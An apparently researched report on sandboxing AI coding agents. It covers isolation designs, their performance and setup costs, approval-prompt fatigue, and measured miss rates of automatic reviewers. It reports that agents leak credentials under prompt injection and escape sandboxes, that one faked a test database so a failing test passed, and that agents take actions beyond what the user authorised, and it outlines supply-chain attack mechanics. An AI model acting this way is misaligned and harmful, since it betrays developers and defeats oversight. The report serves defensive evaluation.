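According to Anthropic's May 2026 account, code that Claude runs in claude.ai, its chat service, goes into a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last only for the session. Since the code doesn't run on the customer's laptop, the container is meant to protect Anthropic and its other customers, whose data sits on the same infrastructure.

Claude Code needs the developer's own files and tools, so Anthropic gave it a process sandbox and relies on the user to judge exceptions. Anthropic reasons that the average user is a developer who can read shell commands and already installs untrusted packages every week. Cowork's users are office workers, and Anthropic doesn't expect them to evaluate a command like `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`. Cowork therefore runs code in a full virtual machine that contains only the folder the user selected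 and Claude's settings folder.

Cowork's agent originally ran inside the virtual machine, where nothing had the authority to grant it an exception. But whenever the machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent outside and kept only its code execution inside. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some of them have to connect to databases on the user's computer. It says that moving the agent had minimal impact on security. Moving the MCP servers was more of a concession, since Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user chooses to install.

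Running Cowork in a virtual machine also hides its activity from the software many companies use to monitor employees' computers for signs of attack. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't live monitoring. A company with good monitoring and a weak network policy might be safer with a less isolated agent that its security team can observe.

In Anthropic's experience, the standard parts, virtual machines and gVisor, were dependable, but the allowlist proxy that the company had written itself failed. Anthropic is reporting on its own products, but its account describes several embarrassing failures in detail, which makes it more credible. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, praised that detail and complained that most sandbox products have too little documentation for outsiders to know how far to trust them.

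Anthropic recommends matching the strength of isolation to the user's ability to oversee the agent. The principle is sound, but that ability depends less on expertise than on attention. In the phishing exercise of February 2026, an Anthropic employee launched the malicious prompt, and Claude sent out the AWS credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic says that users tired of approving actions within weeks of Claude Code's launch. A developer who has stopped reading approval requests, or is asleep, oversees the agent no better than an office worker who can't understand them. Anthropic accepts this for unattended work, where it says the command sandbox alone isn't enough.

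### When the boundary fails

Sandboxes do not always work as designed. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in July 2026 researchers disclosed failures in the sandbox boundaries of several coding agents. The same month, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Prasakis cites this attack as evidence of how hard powerful agents are to contain.

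Containment is therefore partial, and it is weaker against a very capable agent. A hostile package usually runs a fixed script, which fails if the sandbox blocks the steps it relies on. An agent can read the error, guess what the sandbox blocks, and try something else, many times in a night. Sandbox settings that are adequate for running `npm test` today may not be adequate for a stronger model.

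The best argument for a separate machine is that the developer has far less to lose if the agent escapes. A rented server might hold only one repository and a short-lived token, which exposes much less than a laptop would. Other people's systems may still be at risk if the agent can reach the internet.

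## What sandboxing costs in time, setup and broken work

Commands may run more slowly when a coding agent works in a sandbox. Somebody also has to install the sandbox, give it the tools the project needs, and update the list of exceptions as the project changes. Some work fails because the sandbox blocks a file or connection that the task depends on. Hosted sandboxes also charge a fee. Most published measurements are of the slowdown, which is the easiest of these drawbacks to measure and, for most developers, probably the smallest.

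### How much of a run a sandbox can slow down

A sandbox slows only the commands that run inside it. It doesn't lengthen the agent's wait for the model's replies, which usually come from a remote server.

Estimates of how agents spend their run time vary widely. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) puts local command execution at 39% of total time, averaged over three coding benchmarks, with waiting for the model taking up most of the rest. *AgentCgroup* (2026) attributes 55–60% to work done by the operating system, but its data come from one benchmark and one agent program. *Airlock* (2026) reports that model calls took over 70% of the time, but its agent was general-purpose, and some of the tasks involved images or web searches.

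If commands take 39–60% of a run, a sandbox that makes every command 10% slower lengthens the run by 4–6%. A ten-minute repair would take about half a minute longer. The share of a run spent on commands depends heavily on the project, since a test suite can take two seconds or twenty minutes.

### Measured slowdowns and their baselines

Starting a sandbox takes time, and an agent may run hundreds of commands. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) timed the trivial command `echo` on a Linux workstation. Their process sandbox, also called Sandlock, uses Landlock and seccomp and added about 5 milliseconds. The command took roughly 44 times as long in a new Docker container as in Sandlock. They also list approximate startup times for other tools. The right-hand column multiplies those times by 300 to show the total for an agent that starts a new sandbox for each of 300 commands.

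| Mechanism | Approximate startup | 300 separate starts |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 milliseconds | 2 seconds |
| Bubblewrap or Firejail, a similar Linux tool | 30 milliseconds | 9 seconds |
| Firecracker microVM | 100 milliseconds | 30 seconds |
| gVisor | 200 milliseconds | 1 minute |
| Docker container | 300 milliseconds | 1.5 minutes |

Even the delay in the bottom row is tolerable over a long task. Most developers will never encounter it, because products built on containers or microVMs commonly start one only once per session.

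After startup, a process sandbox adds little delay. Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, handled requests as fast under Sandlock as without it, but only about 76% as fast in Docker. Small network messages slowed from 20 to 55 millionths of a second per exchange when Sandlock had to check each one, too little to notice next to a model call lasting seconds. Redis isn't much like a software build, though, and Wang and a coauthor ran `make`, `node` and `pytest` in the sandbox only to check that they worked. Wang also works for the company that develops Sandlock.

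Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, measured a larger slowdown for a sandbox that can undo failed commands. Yan's prototype copies the project before a command that changes files and restores the copy if the command fails. Installing a Python package took 6.51 seconds this way and 4.69 seconds without the sandbox. Yan reports the overhead as 14.5%, but these two times give a slowdown of about 39%.

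Copying a 250 MB project took most of the extra 1.82 seconds. At the same rate, a project ten times as large would add about 18 seconds to every such command. Developers who want isolation without undo can avoid this delay, and those who want both can probably make it much shorter. Yan's test machine used ZFS, a filesystem that can take a snapshot without copying every file, but the prototype made full copies to work on other systems too.

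Airlock has relatively high overhead. It puts the agent in one virtual machine and the software that enforces its limits in another, and the processor protects each machine's memory from the other and from the host. Abdollahi and colleagues compared it with NVIDIA's OpenShell, which is itself a sandbox, running in a single protected virtual machine. With Airlock, local tool calls took 1.28 seconds on average, up 23% from 1.04, and whole tasks took 91.4 seconds, up 7% from 85.7. These increases come from replacing a strong sandbox with a stronger one, so a developer who has no sandbox can't use them to estimate how much a first one would slow the agent down.

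The slowdown also depended on the kind of work. Tool calls in disk-heavy tasks were no slower under Airlock, while those in network-heavy tasks took 39% longer. Adding a tamper-proof log raised the average task time to 95.0 seconds, mainly because each new secure connection had to wait about a quarter of a second for the log to record it. The prototype ran on a development board that only approximates the intended hardware, which its designers expect to be faster.

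*Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that, in a healthcare deployment, gVisor added 2–5 milliseconds to opening a network connection and 20–40% to reading files in sequence. The paper considers this acceptable because its agents spend most of their time waiting for a model. That reasoning is weaker for coding agents, which may have to wait while a compiler or test runner opens thousands of files. None of these papers reports how long a software build takes under gVisor or in an ordinary microVM, which is what a developer choosing between them would most want to know. Anyone considering either for a large project can time its test suite with and without the sandbox, which takes a few minutes once the sandbox works.

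Memory can be a bigger problem than speed on a laptop. *AgentCgroup* found that peak memory use was 15.4 times the average. A virtual machine with a fixed memory allotment needs enough for the peak, so most of that memory is usually unused. A developer who runs four agents in four such machines could run out of memory while the agents are doing very little.

### Installing and equipping the sandbox

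A process sandbox needs the least setup because it uses the tools, files and settings already on the computer. In Claude Code, developers can turn it on through the `/sandbox` command. A new container or virtual machine has none of the developer's tools, logins or shell settings until somebody adds them.

VirtusLab, a software consultancy that compared about twenty tools for isolating agents on a developer's machine, considers containers a practical middle ground. Many teams already use Docker and can describe the whole environment in one short file. VirtusLab thinks virtual machines add "an order of magnitude more operational and conceptual overhead", since the developer also has to manage snapshots, disk images and file sharing. It did not base this view on measurements, and products such as Docker Sandboxes now handle much of the extra work.

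Prasakis tested how much they handle. He tried five microVM sandboxes for Macs on 23 everyday jobs, such as sharing a folder, opening a port and keeping installed packages after a restart. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel could each do 19, and the other three could each do 12. Prasakis wrote SideKernel and did the grading himself, so the ranking needs some caution. The individual failures are more useful to someone deciding whether to adopt a microVM:

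- In three of the five, the developer had to list the ports to open before the sandbox started. If a test server picks an unexpected port, the developer has to restart the sandbox.
- Bringing in a file from outside the project usually meant opening another terminal and typing a command with the sandbox's name and the destination path.
- In all five, programs inside the sandbox received no notice when the developer edited a shared file from the Mac. A development server that relies on such notices wouldn't reload the page after an edit.
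- SideKernel runs Linux, so developers can't use it to test a native Mac application.

Because the sandbox starts and the agent runs, a developer may not discover a missing feature until days after installation, in the middle of other work.

### When the sandbox blocks something the task needs

Suppose the test in auth.ts looks up a user in a database running on the developer's laptop, on port 5432. The test connects to `localhost`, the standard name for the computer a program is running on. But inside the sandbox on Linux, `localhost` means the command's own network namespace, where no database is running. The test fails with "connection refused", the same error it would give if the developer had forgotten to start the database.

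The agent can respond to this misleading error in several ways. It may run the test again, in case the database was slow to start. It may install a second database inside the sandbox, or replace the database in the test with a fake one that always returns the expected user. It may stop and report that it can't connect. Or, if the product allows it, the agent may ask to run the test outside the sandbox.

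Asking takes the developer a few seconds, and stopping takes a few minutes. The developer could lose much more time to the fake database, because the test passes and there is no obvious reason to look at it again.

A blocked internet address is easier to handle in Claude Code when a person is present, because Claude Code shows a prompt that names the host. In a headless run, the agent has to interpret an error instead.

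Agents don't always interpret these errors well. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report that when Cursor tested its sandbox, agents kept repeating the same blocked command without requesting wider permissions. Cursor then changed the output of failed commands to show which restriction had blocked them and, in some cases, to suggest asking for more access. They write that agents recovered far better afterwards, but give no figures. Yan saw a very small model make much the same mistake and recommends telling the model in its instructions that it is working in a sandbox. Poor error messages therefore cause some of the disruption from blocked commands, and developers can improve them without loosening any limit.

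*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough measurement of how sandboxing hinders coding agents. The study ran coding agents built on 12 models through the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a command-line benchmark. Each agent attempted each task three times under three sets of limits. The open setting gave the agent administrator rights, a writable disk and unrestricted network access. The middle setting removed only the administrator rights. The strict setting also limited network access to an allowlist, made the disk read-only outside a few directories, and restricted privileges further.

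Under the strict setting, the success rates of all 12 models fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and their average cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest rise in cost, from about $0.52 to $1.39 per task. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success, and its cost rose by 21.4%.

Most of the additional failures were runs that ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution. Few agents stopped early, which would have been better for developers because an early stop wastes little time and is obvious, while a wrong solution has to be found.

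Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible under the strict setting because they required something it forbade. For 32 others, the benchmark's own solution no longer worked, but the researchers found another that did. In two tasks, the automatic checker rejected valid solutions, so the reported losses are slightly too high.

A more serious problem in applying these results to a laptop is that agents there normally run without administrator rights already, so the relevant comparison is between the middle and strict settings. The paper gives results for all three settings for two of the models. Costs are for one pass through all 89 tasks.

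| Setting | GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex: success | Cost | Grok 4.5 in Grok Build: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 71.9% | $13.28 | 82.0% | $46.20 |
| No administrator rights | 56.6% | $14.25 | 73.0% | $81.59 |
| Strict | 53.9% | $15.41 | 74.9% | $123.49 |

Nearly all the drop in success came from removing administrator rights. Moving from the middle to the strict setting lowered Luna's success rate by another 2.7 points and raised Grok's by 1.9, but with three attempts per task, differences this small could be chance. The same move raised Grok's costs by half and Luna's by 8%. For these two models, then, the file and network limits made the work more expensive without making it much less successful. However, the strict setting also tightened privileges, so the file and network limits may not account for all of these changes.

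The experiment also resembles a headless run more than an interactive session. The researchers didn't tell the agents about the limits, and nobody was available to approve exceptions. A developer who was present could have allowed a blocked host in seconds, so the limits should disrupt work less in interactive use, provided the agent asks for access.

### Keeping the exceptions up to date

Giving the login test access to its database takes one change to the settings, but a growing project will need more. The tests might later need a payment service, a package might move its downloads to a different host, or a new build tool might need to keep a cache in the home directory. Anthropic has called sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. It had some reason to stress the drawbacks, since it was introducing auto mode, a competing way to reduce prompts,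 but the description fits projects that keep changing in this way.

Much of the work is finding out what the sandbox blocked. A good log shows the exact file or destination, so the developer can decide whether to allow it. VirtusLab warns that without such a log, people guess at the cause or turn off isolation to get their work done. It considers poor logging the biggest gap in the tools it compared, and found that only Leash came with a complete record of both file and network activity. In Prasakis's test of five products, only Docker Sandboxes listed the domains a sandbox had contacted. Its users can quickly allow or block a domain from the same terminal interface.

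The list of exceptions may stay short for common tools. Wang and Zheng ran Python, `make`, `node` and `pytest` unmodified after granting access to the tools' temporary directories. Developers should expect more trouble with less common tools, which Wang and Zheng haven't yet tested systematically. A team can also share the work by keeping sandbox settings in the repository, so that one person's fix reaches everyone. The team should review changes to those settings as carefully as code changes, since a bad exception also reaches everyone.

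### Who uses a sandbox, and why others don't

For the SideKernel paper, published in October 2026, Prasakis surveyed people about their experience with sandboxes for coding agents. Of the 68 respondents who used coding agents, 26 used a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one, and 35 had never used one.

The 35 could give more than one reason. Most of them, 21, had never considered a sandbox and so hadn't weighed its costs. Eleven knew of no good options, 9 thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort for their work, 7 considered their agent's built-in sandbox sufficient, and 4 had looked into sandboxing and found it too difficult. The 7 who relied on a built-in sandbox arguably count as users, which would bring the number of users to 33 of 68.

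The 33 current and former sandbox users complained mostly about setup and connections. Eight had to set up everything from scratch, 8 had trouble with ports, `localhost` or networking, and 7 found sharing files hard or slow. Only 4 said the sandbox was slow or slowed their machine. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. Of the 7 former users, 6 said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

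Prasakis recruited his small sample informally, through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich, and online groups at Georgia Tech. A third of the respondents worked in cybersecurity. He treats the answers as anecdotal and suspects that sandbox use among developers in general is well below the 38% he recorded.

The complaints also come mainly from people with heavier sandboxes. Of the 26 current users, 12 used Docker Sandboxes and 9 used full virtual machines, so the trouble with file sharing and missing tools probably applies less to process sandboxes, though trouble with ports applies to both. Still, if slowness were the main problem with sandboxing, more than 4 of 33 people would probably have mentioned it.

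### Who saves time

A sandbox can also save a developer time, because a product can let sandboxed commands run without asking for approval. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland reported in a February 2026 Cursor post that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. By then, about a third of requests on the platforms Cursor supported used the sandbox.

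Anthropic and Cursor reported these figures about their own products, and neither explained in its post how many sessions the figure covered or how similar the compared sessions were. Developers may, for example, have used the sandbox more for routine tasks that would have needed fewer approvals anyway. The two percentages also aren't comparable, because Anthropic counted prompts and Cursor counted stops.

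Neither company measured the minutes saved, but a rough example shows the scale. If a session has 50 prompts and each takes the developer 10 seconds, approvals take a little over eight minutes. Cutting the prompts by 84% leaves 8 and saves seven minutes, while a 5-millisecond startup delay on 300 commands adds a second and a half. The real saving could be larger, because a developer who is doing something else may not see a prompt for half an hour.

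Sandboxing saves this time only if the developer would otherwise approve commands by hand. Developers normally did so in October 2025, when Claude Code asked before running most commands. In auto mode, now the default, the reviewer hands over to a person only after it has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in total, according to Anthropic's description of the design. Auto mode therefore already removes most of the interruptions that Anthropic's 84% figure refers to.

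A sandbox saves time by reducing approval prompts, so it saves the most for people who read and approve each command, though their reviews already give them some protection. Bypass mode has no prompts to remove, so for its users a sandbox can only add delays, setup and failures, and its whole value is the harm it prevents. These users have the most to gain in safety, but they will notice only the drawbacks until something goes wrong, which may help explain why people give up on sandboxes.

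Sandboxing may save less for developers who use an automatic reviewer. In the mode Cursor recommends, each command that stays in the sandbox avoids a call to the reviewing model, which saves a little waiting and some computing but almost none of the developer's attention.

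## How much approval prompts and automatic reviewers catch

How much a sandbox adds depends on how many harmful commands get past permission prompts and automatic reviewers. Most measurements come from Anthropic, which sells the product it measured, but outside researchers have also studied how developers approve actions and how well Claude Code's reviewer works.

### How people answer permission prompts

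In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, it put the figure at 97% and took this as a sign that many users click without reading. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because if 99% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful person will approve 99% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which suggests more strongly that many don't read the permission prompts, though people may reject a plan over taste.

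Many developers also set things up so that they see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule pre-approving some shell commands. Anthropic counted 5% with a rule that allowed any shell command and another 43% with rules for interpreters such as `python` or `node`, which allow nearly as much because an interpreter can run any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

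*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) supports this with an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even a careful code review can miss a stolen key or an emptied database, because these may leave no trace in the code.

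Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without careful review more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents and also see more prompts, but the survey doesn't establish that. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the 61% may not hold for developers in general.

Reviewing a command is also hard, because a developer has to judge both what it will do and whether it fits the task they delegated (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026). The paper reviews research on security warnings, which found that people pay less attention as warnings repeat.

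### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic tried to measure this inattention directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work on code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

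The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, and subtraction gives the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

These testers refused only about 5% of the commands that the reviewer missed, so adding their check after the reviewer's would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943. The missed commands were probably harder for people to recognise too.

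The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may explain the drop, but the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. Anthropic's post doesn't explain how the organisers chose when to show the dangerous prompt.

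The study used an artificial codebase, and the testers had no keys, customers or unfinished work of their own to lose. A developer about to change their employer's production database would probably read approval prompts more carefully. Anthropic also sells the reviewer that performed best. The commands were obviously dangerous from their text, which favors a reviewer that relies on that text.

The 13.6% refusal rate is therefore probably too low for developers working on systems they care about. But they would have to refuse more than six times as many dangerous commands to match the reviewer, and few people are likely to manage that late in a long session. Willison readily accepted that the reviewer beats constant human approval, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

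The number of dangerous commands that would have run matters more to a decision about sandboxing than the number caught. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, all would have run in bypass mode, 910 with the testers' approvals, and 116 in auto mode. A sandbox would therefore have to contain almost as many dangerous commands behind an inattentive person as in bypass mode, and about eight times as many as behind auto mode's reviewer.

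### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the developer's own rules to each action the agent proposes. It then allows most reads and most edits inside the project directory without review. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the reviewer, which currently runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

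In auto mode, Claude Code ignores very broad allow rules, such as one that permits every Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the reviewer. Narrow rules still apply, so if a developer has permanently approved `npm test`, that command runs without review, even though it can run any code in the project.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls, and the project's CLAUDE.md instructions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve a bad action. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions. But this means that if the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, the reviewer can't check whether the agent found that number in a list or made it up.

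The reviewer then checks the action against a list of blocked actions, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, sending secrets to outside services, or deploying to production. It also checks for exceptions and whether the user's words authorised this particular action. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them from the server. Users can add limits in conversation, such as "don't push", but a limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for any limit that must hold.

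The review design that Anthropic described in March had two stages. The first was a quick yes-or-no filter, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flagged an action, the model ran again on the same information, this time with reasoning before the decision.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

A reviewer can let a harmful action through or block a harmless one. Anthropic measured both errors for the first filter alone and for the complete process:

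| Test | First filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents: share blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions: share missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out: share missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode pleasant to use. It cut the number of ordinary actions blocked from about 850 to 40, but it also more than doubled the share of overeager actions that got through, to 17%. Anthropic could have shipped a stricter reviewer, but it would have blocked roughly twenty times as many ordinary actions. The 17% therefore reflects a product decision as well as the model's ability.

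The 17% figure represents about nine of 52 actions, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but overestimated how much the user had agreed to.

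Given the 17% figure, Anthropic calls the reviewer a substantial improvement for people in bypass mode and "arguably a regression" for those who carefully check every action. Few of the 1,053 testers would have checked that carefully.

The reviewer later improved, at least against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of the ones the old version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

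The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch known examples. But the attacks were synthetic and deliberately difficult, so the 7% doesn't estimate how often the reviewer fails in ordinary use or replace the 17% for overeager actions. In separate prompt injection tests that Anthropic commissioned, no attack on three of its newest models succeeded in auto mode.

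OpenAI built a similar reviewer for Codex, but it examines only actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer examined the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

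OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions. This doesn't show that it is better than Anthropic's, because the two companies used different test cases. Whether the reviewer works alongside a sandbox matters more. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer decides only on actions the sandbox doesn't already permit. In Claude Code with its sandbox off, a command that the reviewer wrongly approves runs with the developer's full access. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating their reviewer as a security guarantee and don't expect systems of this kind to provide one.

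### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result for Claude Code. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The researchers wrote 128 requests of the kind engineers make when they manage servers and deployments. Each made the user's goal clear but left something open, such as which systems to change or how far the change should reach. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers checked each against what the user had authorised.

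Part of the explanation is that 36.8% of the actions never went to the reviewer. These were edits to files inside the project, which Claude Code exempts from review because developers can inspect and undo them with git. That reasoning works for source code but less well for a file that controls live infrastructure. A normal sandbox would also have allowed these edits, since they were inside the workspace.

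The exemption accounts for only a small part of the gap. Among the 160 actions that the reviewer did judge, it still missed 70.3% of the harmful ones. It blocked 29.7% of harmful actions and 31.9% of harmless ones, so it was no more likely to block a harmful action than a harmless one.

The main difference is the choice of test cases. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions came from real work, where the user's wishes are often fairly clear. The 128 requests concentrate on how much a vague instruction permits, which is the question the reviewer handles worst. Ji and colleagues also attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the workload. They published in April 2026, so they tested the reviewer before the later improvements.

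Both figures count only actions that had already gone too far, so neither gives the share of sessions that end in harm. The 17% figure is probably the better guide for a developer who names the branch, database or server to change, but the true rate could be much closer to 81% for someone who tells an agent to tidy up the staging environment and then leaves. Writing a more precise request takes less work than setting up any sandbox, and it helps where a sandbox can't, such as when the agent has permission to change the wrong server.

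### Comparing users who chose their own mode

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

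Unlike the tester study, this comparison involves real projects, but Anthropic let developers choose their mode. Some may have kept manual approval because they were working on production systems, where mistakes are more serious. Auto mode's early users may have been more experienced, or may have had better backups and test environments. The bias could also make auto mode look worse, if people saved it for their longest and most ambitious tasks.

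The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, ten of which ended in serious harm. If the safety system flagged 160 manual sessions and 400 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the percentages would be about 6% and 2.5%, even though both modes were equally harmful. Auto mode sessions may well be flagged more often if they run longer and contain more actions. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in either mode, so the result supports the tester study only weakly.

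Anthropic's claim about productivity has the same weakness. Among companies on its Team and Enterprise plans that adopted auto mode, users of the mode produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review). Some gain is plausible, because the agent spends less time waiting for approval. But enthusiastic users may have already been submitting more changes before they switched, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure their size or quality. Comparing the same developers before and after the switch would be more convincing, and randomly assigning developers to use the mode would be better still.

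Partly because of these findings, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. It later extended the default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. As recently as the launch in March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described the mode as a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments.

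Anthropic's evidence gives good reason to replace routine prompts with auto mode, because it compares auto mode with what users do when prompts appear. It doesn't show that isolation is unnecessary, since none of the August tests compared auto mode with a sandbox. The new default also does less for developers who had already made bypass mode their default. They have the least protection, and they stay in bypass mode unless they accept an offer to switch.

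### What a command's text leaves out

Better judgement can't prevent every miss. The reviewer approves `npm test` before it runs and doesn't monitor the running program, so it would miss a hostile package loaded by that command during the login repair. A careful human given the same prompt would have approved the command too.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the command `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what gets deleted, so the same command might remove only the build directory in one project but the source code and entire git history in another.

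One test used 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that also deleted or overwrote a project file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without an approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% in auto mode, so auto mode's reviewer prevented only about one in eight harmful outcomes.

A stricter reviewer doesn't solve this. When the researchers gave another reviewing model the full conversation, harm fell to 17.6%, but the model also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins because it had no way to tell them apart from the harmful versions.

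The researchers' own system, Caper, first runs each command in a container with no network access and records its effects. A reviewing model then checks those effects and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. Replacing Claude Code's usual reviewer with this sandboxed review reduced harm to 6.9%, and Caper blocked only 2.0% of the safe twins. The container added about half a second to each command that Caper allowed.

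These rates need some caution because the researchers built the tasks to hide harm and also designed the system that performed best. They ran Claude Code with other companies' models as both agent and reviewer, so the 62.7% doesn't measure the product that Anthropic's customers use. On a broader set of 682 tasks with more varied kinds of harm, auto mode reduced harmful outcomes from 19.7% to 14.8%. Still, a more capable reviewer would have the same difficulty with the twins, because it receives nothing that distinguishes them.

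An ordinary sandbox would not have prevented most of the harm in the 102 tasks either, because the tools damaged files inside the workspace. The reviewer can stop some actions that a sandbox permits. For example, auto mode by default blocks a push that overwrites a colleague's work, even if the sandbox allows connections to GitHub.

For many projects, the most common command with hidden contents is package installation. By default, Claude Code's reviewer lets the agent install packages that the project already declares in its manifest, the file listing the outside code it needs. Willison (2026) quoted the reviewer's rules as of the March launch in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, and they didn't extend this permission to package names that the agent chose itself. The distinction is sensible because a model can pick a wrong or misspelt name, and requiring approval for every declared package would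 bring back much of the tedium that auto mode removes.

But declaring a package as a dependency doesn't show that its current version is safe. Willison gave the example of LiteLLM, a Python package hit by a supply-chain attack that same morning. A project that listed it without pinning a version could have received hostile code through a routine installation. He still wanted a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections, which continue to apply after the installation has started.

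## Installing packages from public registries

Suppose the login test fails again, this time because the project has no package for decoding login tokens. The agent runs `npm install` to add one. Within seconds, the laptop may hold code from dozens of people the developer has never heard of, and some of it may already have run.

### One install, step by step

To install a package, the agent first needs its name, which it may take from the project's manifest, recall from the model's training, or copy from a web page or an instruction file.

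npm then asks the registry which version to download. Manifests usually give a range, so `^3.0.6` accepts version 3.0.6 and any later release that begins with 3. The package has dependencies with ranges of their own, and one name can bring in dozens of packages that neither the agent nor the developer chose. Attackers benefit from these ranges. When a worm compromised 317 npm packages, projects that used ranges picked up the bad releases automatically, according to SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again*.

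When an agent installs npm packages, npm runs their install scripts with the agent's permissions. Honest packages use these scripts to compile components or download extra files. Phoenix Security's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes an attack on 170 npm packages in which the hostile script ran on `npm install`, even if nothing later imported the package. Python can also run a package's code without an import, because a `.pth` file in the folder of installed packages can contain code that runs whenever Python starts. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* points out that attackers still exploit this feature.

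The agent then reruns the tests, which import the new package. This runs the package's code again, now with access to whatever the tests need, such as a database password. If the tests pass and the developer merges the change, the package becomes part of the product.

| Step | File limits | Network limits |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks a name | No effect | No effect |
| npm downloads the packages | Keep them in the workspace | Allow the download, because the registry is on the allowlist |
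| Install scripts run | Block changes to startup files, but by default leave most secrets readable | Block uploads to sites that aren't on the allowlist |
| Tests import the package | Same as for install scripts | Same as for install scripts |
| The developer runs the project in an ordinary terminal | No effect | No effect |
| The product ships with the package inside | No effect | No effect |

The allowlist determines how much the network limits help against theft. SafeDep found that the worm sent stolen data to the attacker's own server, disguised as performance data, and also committed it to public GitHub repositories. An allowlist containing only the npm registry would have blocked both routes, but adding GitHub could have left the GitHub route open.

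The last row may describe the most damaging outcome, because hostile code in a product runs next to customers' data. Checking which packages enter the project can prevent this, but sandboxing the agent can't.

### Package names that models invent

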